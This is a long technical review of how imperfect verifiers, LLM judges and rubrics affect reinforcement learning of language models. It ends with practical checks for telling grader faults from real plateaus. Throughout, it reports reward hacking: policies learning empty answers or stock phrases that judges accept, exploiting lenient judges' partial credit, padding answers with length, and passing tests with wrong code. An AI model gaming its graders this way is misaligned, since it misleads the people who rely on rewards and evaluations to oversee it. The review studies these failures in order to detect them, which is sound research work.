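Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared two language models as graders of short Python programs. The grader predicted from the code whether each program would pass its three tests. The researchers could run the same tests to check both the grader and the policy, Qwen3 8B. Before training, the policy's score (roughly the average share of tests passed) was 0.487 on 90 validation problems.

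With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the training program ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. Gupta and Joshi classify this run as a plateau, but the decline looks more like the start of reward hacking.

Both graders recognised more than 90% of the passing results. The smaller one's main weakness was that more of the results it accepted were wrong. The weaker policy may explain part of that difference, because a grader has more chances to accept wrong results when there are more of them. Each grader had only one training run, and the two never graded the same programs. The experiment shows that the choice of grader can make a large difference, but it cannot separate the effect of false acceptances from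 other differences between the two models.

Training can collapse when a grader accepts answers it should reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase because an LLM judge accepted it as an answer. In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

Other false acceptances are nearly harmless. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, gaps in MBPP's original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. The gaps differed from problem to problem, so the policy could not learn one exploit that worked on all of them, as it can when a grader accepts empty answers.

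### Two kinds of noise

Several studies conclude that training tolerates a great deal of noise in the reward, while one calls noisy data destructive. They disagree mostly because they mean different things by noise.

In the experiments that showed high tolerance for wrong rewards, researchers flipped the rewards at random. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped them for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

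Plesner and colleagues flipped the test results for whole groups of rollouts, choosing new groups at each step. With 20% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was within one percentage point of its score with correct rewards (95% interval: 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better). With 30% flipped, the average was about two points lower. The peak score fell by eight points with 40% flipped and by thirty with 50% flipped.

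The mathematics of GRPO explains much of this. Flipping every pass-or-fail result in a group reverses all of its advantages. If the advantages of a group would have been $A$ and the chance of a flip is $p$, the expected advantages are

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With $p$ at 0.2, the average signal still points in the right direction and keeps 60% of its strength. At 0.5 it disappears, but in practice the policy still learned a little, probably because the researchers kept a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

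Flipping individual results does more harm than flipping whole groups, because it can scramble the ranking within a group instead of preserving or reversing it. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of results for single rollouts or single tests, Qwen3 8B's peak score fell from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864. They ran each setting only twice.

In the theory of Rad and colleagues, random errors slow learning, but a policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader as long as J is positive. Their programming experiments confirm that learning changes direction when J crosses zero. However, ordinary training ends long before a policy would reach the accuracy it would have with a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi report that with a J of 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with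 correct rewards. The formula for the training signal, J/σ, suggests why. When most outputs are wrong, false acceptances add more variance to the rewards than false rejections do, so they weaken the signal more.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines training in which the reference answers themselves are wrong. Earlier work had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from reference answers that were supposedly all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang removed the roughly 16% of those answers that were actually correct and repeated the training. The model trained on only wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

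The wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce. The average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references. Egashira and colleagues saw the same misleading sign of success with exploitable false acceptances.

A wrong reference answer differs from a random flip of the reward in two ways. It produces the same error every time the question comes up, so repetition cannot average it out. It also rewards only the wrong answer that matches it, whereas flipping the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer equally. Because the checker also rejects all correct answers to that question, the question's J is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the matching answer, even if J for the whole dataset is positive.

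Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which give the same verdict on the same answer every time. They are right, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their flips do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. But "destructive" overstates the effect of a few wrong references. When 10% of the references were wrong, the average loss across the mathematics tests was 1.5 points, and it grew steadily to 9.8 points as the share rose to 100%.

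Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors using BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. That loss is substantial, but the share of faulty examples was also very high. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help. In the mathematics experiments, it failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, probably because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every question.

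Training also appears to tolerate wrong rewards better with some models than with others. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, whereas Qwen2.5-7B coped with 40%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links such tolerance to how well a model can already do the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were corrupted, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards but generalised poorly. A checker identified the wrong answers, so some may have been correct, as in the data that Zhu and Kang had to clean.

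Qwen models can improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so models in general probably tolerate faulty rewards less well than the evidence suggests.

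### Occasional use of a perfect checker

A perfect or nearly perfect grader may be too expensive to use throughout training but affordable some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tested alternating between the faulty checker and the perfect one. For the faults that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to bring the true score close to its normal level, though the score rose late.

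Collapse was harder to prevent. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten slowed the collapse only a little. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse but may cost too much to be practical.

In most cases the policy kept the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every rollout full marks, so the policy learned only from the training steps that used the perfect checker. The policy became good at arithmetic, but the faulty checker would still have accepted almost any wrong answer the policy gave.

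## How much do the choice of judge and the wording of the rubric matter?

Training on rubric scores has no perfect checker like the one for arithmetic. Researchers can change the judge or the rubric while keeping the other fixed, but another model usually grades the trained model. Changing either one can move the trained model's score by several points. A judge's price and measured accuracy are poor predictors of which judge will train the best model.

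### One rubric, five judges

*Judging the Judges* trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical questions and rubrics under five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models on 3,931 English HealthBench questions.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
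| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

Training with the best judge produced about twice the gain of training with the worst. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek tied for best, but the tie probably overstates how well GPT-4o-mini did, since the model trained with DeepSeek scored more than two points higher than the one trained with GPT-4o-mini when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers.

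The ranking also depended on the maximum answer length. On 1,000 of the questions, with a limit of 1,024 tokens instead of 8,192, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. It had learned to write such long answers that 97% of them reached the limit.

There is less evidence that the choice of judge affects how well a model reasons. On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, models trained with the five judges had average accuracies between 34.5% and 40.6%, over five training runs per judge. When the researchers tested one trained model per judge with the answer options shuffled ten ways, the range narrowed to between 36.1% and 38.4%. The untrained model scored 37.0% on the shuffled test.

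### Combining two judges

Averaging two judges' ratings did not help. With Gemini and DeepSeek, it led to a score of 0.307, between those for Gemini alone (0.296) and DeepSeek alone (0.338). The paper's own method, RaRE, adds two steps.

The first step gives more weight to the more confident judge. A judge that has to output a rating from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each digit before choosing one. RaRE uses these probabilities to calculate the judge's expected rating, $E$, and the variance of the rating. The confidence, $c$, is 1/(1 + variance), and the reward from two judges is

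$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{5} \cdot \frac{c_1 E_1 + c_2 E_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

For example, one judge might assign 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence 0.92. Another judge, split evenly between 2 and 4, has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for a plain average. The reward is 0.74.

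The second step drops disputed rollouts. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale (30%, or 1.2 points, in the medical experiments), RaRE replaces the rollout's reward with the average of the undisputed rollouts in its group. The rollout's advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. In the example, the ratings differ by 1.1 points, so RaRE would keep the rollout.

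| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.364 |

For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, neither step worked by itself. Weighting by confidence did slightly worse than either judge alone, and dropping disputed rollouts while using whole-number ratings gave only 0.295.

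Most disagreements between judges arise because one is more lenient. In four additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped rollouts. One rubric required the answer to say that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping the rollout keeps the policy from being rewarded for that answer, but also discards DeepSeek's justified low rating. The researchers warn that dropping such rollouts could remove cases in which only one judge detects a safety problem.

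RaRE beat the best single judge by 2.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 2.3 with GLM. Those margins may not be much larger than the variation between training runs. When the researchers tried different thresholds for Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.314 with no rollouts dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Chance probably explains much of the difference, because it is hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it by almost two. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers did repeat the training, RaRE's lead was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

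### Do more accurate judges train better models?

Plesner and colleagues compared more judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark. Three expensive judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as the reference. The table shows some results on the hard HealthBench questions.

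| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | Score of trained 8B model | Score of trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Measuring agreement identified one very weak judge, LFM2, whose verdicts were close to guesses. The smallest model trained with it ended up giving answers about one token long. But agreement did not identify the best judge, and it did not predict that training with Qwen3 8B would leave all three sizes of model worse than before, which the researchers can't explain.

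One reason for the mismatch is that agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. Another is that GRPO ignores errors that affect every answer to a question alike, but agreement counts them as heavily as errors that distort the ranking of the answers.

Training may also tolerate more judge errors when the reward comes from a rubric instead of a single verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges compared answers with a reference, and training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started. Training with Qwen3 Next 80B as the judge still produced a clear improvement, even though it agreed with the reference judges only 65% of the time. The questions had 11 to 18 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict usually changed only a small part of the reward.

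Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 graded answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all its tests, the 8B model trained with Gemma as the judge scored, on average, within one point of the same model trained with the best judge, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing these results. They also tested choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, a rule that a developer could apply in advance. Training with that judge led to scores 2.7 points lower on average than training with the best judge, and 6.2 points lower on the full mix of HealthBench questions, where it achieved less than half of the available improvement.

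The study also doesn't show that a cheap judge trains a model as well as Claude Opus 4.6 would, because it did not use the reference judges for training.

### Verdicts with more detail

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found a mismatch between accuracy and usefulness when they changed the form of the verdict. Their judges either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small models with each of two judges and tested each result on four sets of questions, which gave 16 comparisons.

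The 0–10 ratings led to a higher score than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, they did so in seven of eight, even though its ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in every setting. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, so the policy has more differences to learn from. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings led to a higher score in only three of eight. Most of the score differences were small, and several were within the variation between repeated runs.

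In 10 of the 16 comparisons, judging each criterion in a separate call led to better training than judging them all together. Grouping the criteria made the weaker judge more lenient and led both judges to give more ties.

Judges that gave a verdict first and an explanation afterwards most often produced the best results. The researchers suggest that writing a poor explanation first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. That may be true, but it cannot explain why verdict-first judges also tended to do better than judges that gave no explanation, since neither kind writes an explanation before its verdict. Chance or the wording of the instructions may be responsible for that difference.

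### How far the findings conflict

The two main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The choice of judge still mattered a great deal in the study that recommends cheap judges. Even without the two most harmful judges, the 8B models' scores on hard HealthBench questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.34 depending on the judge, a wider spread than the 4.3 points in *Judging the Judges*. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two best single judges in *Judging the Judges*, is also a cheap model.

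Small test sets may have hidden part of the link between agreement and training results. The hard HealthBench test had 100 questions. With 1,000 questions, *Judging the Judges* had a margin of error of about two points on each score, which implies about six points with 100. Comparing models on the same questions reduces that error, but the order of the judges in the middle of the ranking is still uncertain.

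Two papers disagree about whether GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b is the better judge to train with. In *Judging the Judges*, training with GPT-4o-mini produced the better model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it used the same two judges to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

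The length of training is a plausible explanation, since the runs in *Judging the Judges* stopped after 100 steps. A policy needs time to find a judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short experiment can therefore make a lenient judge look better than a long experiment would. The studies also used different policies and rubric sets, and GPT-4o-mini was the final grader in only one of them, which gave it an advantage there.

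Mahmoud and colleagues measured this exploitation every 25 training steps. They identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, and calculated the share of that credit that three frontier judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

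Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer implied but never stated, or accepted something only related to what the criterion required. A stronger judge therefore makes this sort of exploitation slower and less rewarding, but doesn't remove it.

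All of these studies use language models for at least part of their final scoring, and some policies learn to fool the reference judge as well. Plesner and colleagues had two people check 50 of Claude's verdicts. The checkers found no errors, but those verdicts were only a tiny part of the grading. Zhang, Li and colleagues' final grader, gpt-oss-120b, comes from the same family as the training judge that did best with 0–10 ratings.

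If all the judges favor long, thorough answers, every study will overstate the improvement. On PRBench, the models' answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000 limit, with every training judge. Using several judges reduces the chance that one judge's peculiarities decide the result, but it does not correct a shared preference or a fault in the rubric.

### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

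The rubric's source can matter as much as the judge. The comparison by Gunjal and colleagues of rubrics written with and without a reference answer also included training without any rubric, which helps to show how much the reference answer and the rubric each contribute:

| What the judge received besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
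| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added roughly eight points, while a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. That rubric also led to a slightly higher score than physicians' rubrics did, so the knowledge in the reference answer may matter more than who writes the criteria.

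The rubrics in this table were specific to each question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list for all questions, with criteria such as "response is concise", but it worked less well because it missed what each question required.

A person may not need to write the reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model being trained produced its own reference answer and derived a rubric from it. For two of three models, training with these rubrics worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics. For all three, it worked better than asking a judge directly whether an answer matched the reference. Something false that the model has learned would presumably appear in both the reference answer and the rubric, so this method is riskier on subjects where the model is less accurate.

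Some rubric faults do far more damage than others. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) tested deliberately defective rubrics. According to Gupta and Joshi, negated rubrics, which reward the opposite of what they should, reduced the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it gradually. They compare negated rubrics to a grader with a negative J, whose rewards push the policy in the wrong direction. An incomplete rubric still rewards the right behavior on the qualities it covers.

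### A better judge with the same rubric

An incomplete rubric does more harm when its gaps are all of one kind. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a certain format, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or being correct. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could be misleading, irrelevant or too long.

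To find out whether a good judge could make up for this, they compared the model before and after training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions. The three frontier judges chose between the two versions' answers, first with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges also rated particular qualities on a seven-point scale without using the rubric. Training changed the average ratings as follows:

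| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Both comparisons used the same judges, so a failure to apply the rubric cannot explain the reversal. The trained model did better on the rubric's criteria, but its answers became longer and contained more false claims. It met 42.5% of the "should contain" criteria, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the criteria for avoiding faults.

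A better judge still helped. Training on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on scientific ones, while training on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. But without a rubric, the judges did not prefer the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original.

This is good evidence that a more accurate judge cannot make up for a bad rubric, but it doesn't show which model people would prefer. The comparison with human experts covered individual criteria, not overall preferences, and frontier judges might mark long answers down more than patients or doctors would. The evidence about the cause is also only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a rubric with more criteria that penalize errors to see whether the decline disappeared.

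Part of the problem, the length of answers, may be easy to fix. In *Judging the Judges*, penalizing length during training cut the average answer by more than half without lowering the HealthBench score, though a length penalty does not ensure that the remaining claims are true.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also fail to distinguish between good answers because they all meet its criteria. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most damage, because training makes those answers more common.

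Their argument uses a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r$ is the reward, the optimal policy's probability for each answer is the original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 grows by a factor of about 148 relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0.

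Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the grader ranks them perfectly except that it reverses the order of the best fifth. With the same $\beta$, this mistake lowers average quality about 55 times as much as reversing the worst fifth would. As training becomes stronger and $\beta$ falls, average quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.85 and then declines towards 0.8, because the policy concentrates on answers that the grader wrongly ranks highest. If the grader reverses only the worst fifth, average quality keeps rising towards 1.

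Ordinary rubrics performed worse on answers from a stronger model, where accuracy matters most. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone matched GPT-4.1's own preference on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weaker model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors.

To improve the rubrics, the researchers collected answers from strong models, scored them with the current rubric and gave the top two to GPT-4.1. It looked for a difference in quality and added or refined a criterion to capture it. In one medical case, two excellent answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

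Four rounds of refinement using answers from a variety of strong models raised accuracy on the difficult pairs to 47.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.351 on HealthBench after training with these rubrics, compared with 0.300 with the original ones. Rubrics refined in a single round using answers from a weaker model brought no improvement, with a HealthBench score of 0.291. In longer training, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly with the original rubrics, while with the refined ones it didn't decline until late in training.

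GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and labeled which answers were better, so the accuracy figures mainly measure how well a rubric matches GPT-4.1's own judgments. The HealthBench result is more convincing because physicians wrote that benchmark's rubrics.

### How ChatGPT picked up goblins

Rewards can also teach a model an unintended habit that overall scores don't reveal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary faults, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden change in a training metric. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a grader checking for correctness has no reason to lower the score.

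People were the first to notice ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include those words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

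With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response as they did elsewhere. Its instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, which suggested that training was reinforcing it.

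OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

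Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences in difficulty and subject. It also resembles how algorithms such as GRPO compare outputs during training, where even a small preference can add up over many updates. The 76.2% figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how large it was.

Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion in outputs without the instructions as in outputs with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a feedback loop, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, and those examples now mentioned goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

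OpenAI has not described how the Nerdy reward worked, so it is unclear whether the judge or the criterion was at fault. If the criterion asked for playful language, the model could have learned to mention goblins even from a judge that applied it correctly every time.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training examples that mentioned them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality as an option. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions when the model is used in Codex.

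## How can a grader fault be told from a real plateau?

When a score stops rising, the checks that take the fewest resources test the grader without involving the model, and those that take the most need a second grader or a new training run. Each check misses some faults, so passing one does not show that the grader is reliable. Even when a check finds a fault, the fault may be too small to explain the plateau. For example, if 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, they cannot explain why a model is stuck at 40%.

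### 1. Run known-good and known-bad outputs

A reference solution is an output that experts know to be correct. If the grader rejects it, the fault lies in the grader, the task or the reference solution, since the model did not produce it. Anthropic advises creating one for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work.

*MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office and software tasks for teams of AI agents, found a fault in this way. One task required the agents to refund payments for cancelled health screenings. The booking software marks a payment as "refunded" once the refund is complete, but the grader looked for "confirmed", so it rejected a correct refund. After correcting the check, the developers made sure it was not too loose by trying six wrong refunds, including a duplicate and one for the wrong amount, and the grader rejected all six.

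Testing a grader on a reference solution shows only whether it accepts one way of doing the task. For 12 of its 48 tasks, *MAC-Bench* therefore also tested a valid alternative, such as a different but permitted allocation of flats to households. It added a repaired solution and three kinds of bad output: missing work, records that contradict each other, and damage to something the agents should have left alone. The grader gave the expected verdict on all 72 outputs. In another test, the developers deleted one set of records at a time and found that one check did not detect missing records.

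The simplest bad output to test a grader with is an empty one. *EvoCowork* (2026) ran reference solutions, empty files and corrupt files through the graders for 240 office tasks. Every reference solution got full marks. Empty outputs got zero on all the presentation tasks, but on only 88% of the document tasks and 45% of the spreadsheet tasks. Penalties made some of the other scores negative, but some were positive, so a model could earn credit for delivering nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites a finding that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. In pilot tests for *OmniStepBench* (2026), an LLM judge gave points to empty outputs, so the developers now send such scores to a judge from another model family, which can set them to zero.

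LLM judges also need to be tested on bad outputs that look like the start of an answer. Gupta and Joshi report that when the whole response was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o accepted it 14.6% of the time.

These tests use extreme cases, so they can miss errors on ordinary work. *EvoCowork*'s presentation graders passed all of them, yet their scores differed from human scores by an average of 9.6 points out of 100, the most of any task type. The spreadsheet graders did worst on empty files but were closest to the human scores, with an average difference of 3.8 points.

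### 2. Read failures, and passes too

The transcript of a failed attempt can show whether the model made a mistake or the grader rejected good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned. The grader marked the attempt as a failure.

A small random sample is enough to detect a large problem. If a reader checks 30 failures and finds none unfair, the true share of unfair failures is probably below 10%. The sample should include early and late outputs, because a grader's error rate can change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rate at both the start and the end of training.

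Corrections based only on failures, like those to CORE-Bench, can only raise the score. A team that expects its model to improve may stop checking once the curve looks right, so it also needs to check a sample of passes.

False acceptances can be hard to spot by reading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found fixes that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. *TestJack* (2026) has an AI agent audit code that passed a benchmark's tests. The agent must support each complaint with evidence that someone can run or look up, such as a short program whose output contradicts the specification. A second agent then checks any new tests against the task's instructions, so that the audit does not replace false acceptances with false rejections.

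Reading several attempts at the same task side by side may also help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model was better at detecting cheating by coding agents when it compared ten transcripts than when it was given only one. Its score on a combined measure of accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1, though it still missed most of the subtler cases.

### 3. Look for tasks that the model never solves

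Anthropic says that when a leading model has a 0% success rate over 100 attempts, it is most often a sign of a broken task. One cause is a requirement missing from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location.

A hundred failures do not prove that a task is impossible. A model with a 5% chance of success would fail 100 independent attempts only 0.6% of the time, but one with a 1% chance would still fail them all 37% of the time. The attempts may also not be independent, since a shared fault such as too little memory can make them all fail.

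Anthropic's rule is also much less useful for a small model in training, which may fail thousands of tasks because they are too hard. The grader is a more likely cause if much stronger models fail the same tasks, or if the unsolved tasks share a feature that has little to do with difficulty, such as answers with units. Running a reference solution usually settles the question. This check misses a broken task that a model sometimes passes by luck or from memory, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

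### 4. Plot the scores behind the average

An average can stay flat while the values in it change. Three plots are useful here, and a training program can usually produce them from its logs.

The distribution of scores can point to a grader fault. If the scores are bunched together, the judge may not be distinguishing between answers. If nearly every task either always passes or never passes, the grader may be rejecting a whole category of tasks.

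The pass rate for each criterion can reveal a single faulty rule. If seven criteria improve and the eighth stays near zero, the eighth may be faulty or simply difficult, so the responses that failed it are worth reading.

The share of zero-variance groups shows how much the policy can still learn. Groups that all fail should be counted separately from groups that all pass, because they suggest opposite problems. More all-fail groups suggest that the tasks are too hard or the grader too harsh, while more all-pass groups suggest that the policy has exhausted the tasks or found something the grader always accepts.

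When the reward has several parts, each part needs its own plot. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, combines a judge's score for a plan with a test of whether the plan works. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same score, the total reward can still vary because of the test, which hides the fact that the judge is contributing nothing.

A plateau can also have more than one cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward did not encourage the right behavior and also kept giving whole groups the same score. Three changes addressed the second problem: giving partial credit, dropping the division by the standard deviation, and using a sampling method that avoids groups with identical rewards. The plateau lifted somewhat, but the first problem remained. The book recommends restoring the differences between rewards first, because nobody can diagnose what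 behavior a reward encourages while the model is learning nothing from it.

### 5. Submit rewrites that should not change the score

Xin tested answer checkers by making harmless changes to short answers, such as adding a full stop. The same method works on a long answer, by changing its layout or replacing a phrase with an exact equivalent. An LLM judge should first grade the unchanged answer several times, to show how much its verdict varies by chance.

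The most informative rewrites match how the model writes, because a grader's rejection of a format the model never uses cannot explain the plateau. If the grader rejects a format that has become more common during training, it may be hiding progress.

A grader that accepts everything would pass this check, so the team should also make small changes that ought to lower the score, such as altering one digit or removing a necessary warning. Even together, the two kinds of edit will not show whether the rubric has the right criteria.

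### 6. Regrade saved checkpoints

To tell a grader fault from a real plateau, a second, more trusted grader can score answers to the same questions from an early and a late checkpoint, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the second grader's scores rise while the original grader's stay flat, the model has improved and the original grader has failed to detect it. If only the original grader's scores rise, the model may be exploiting that grader.

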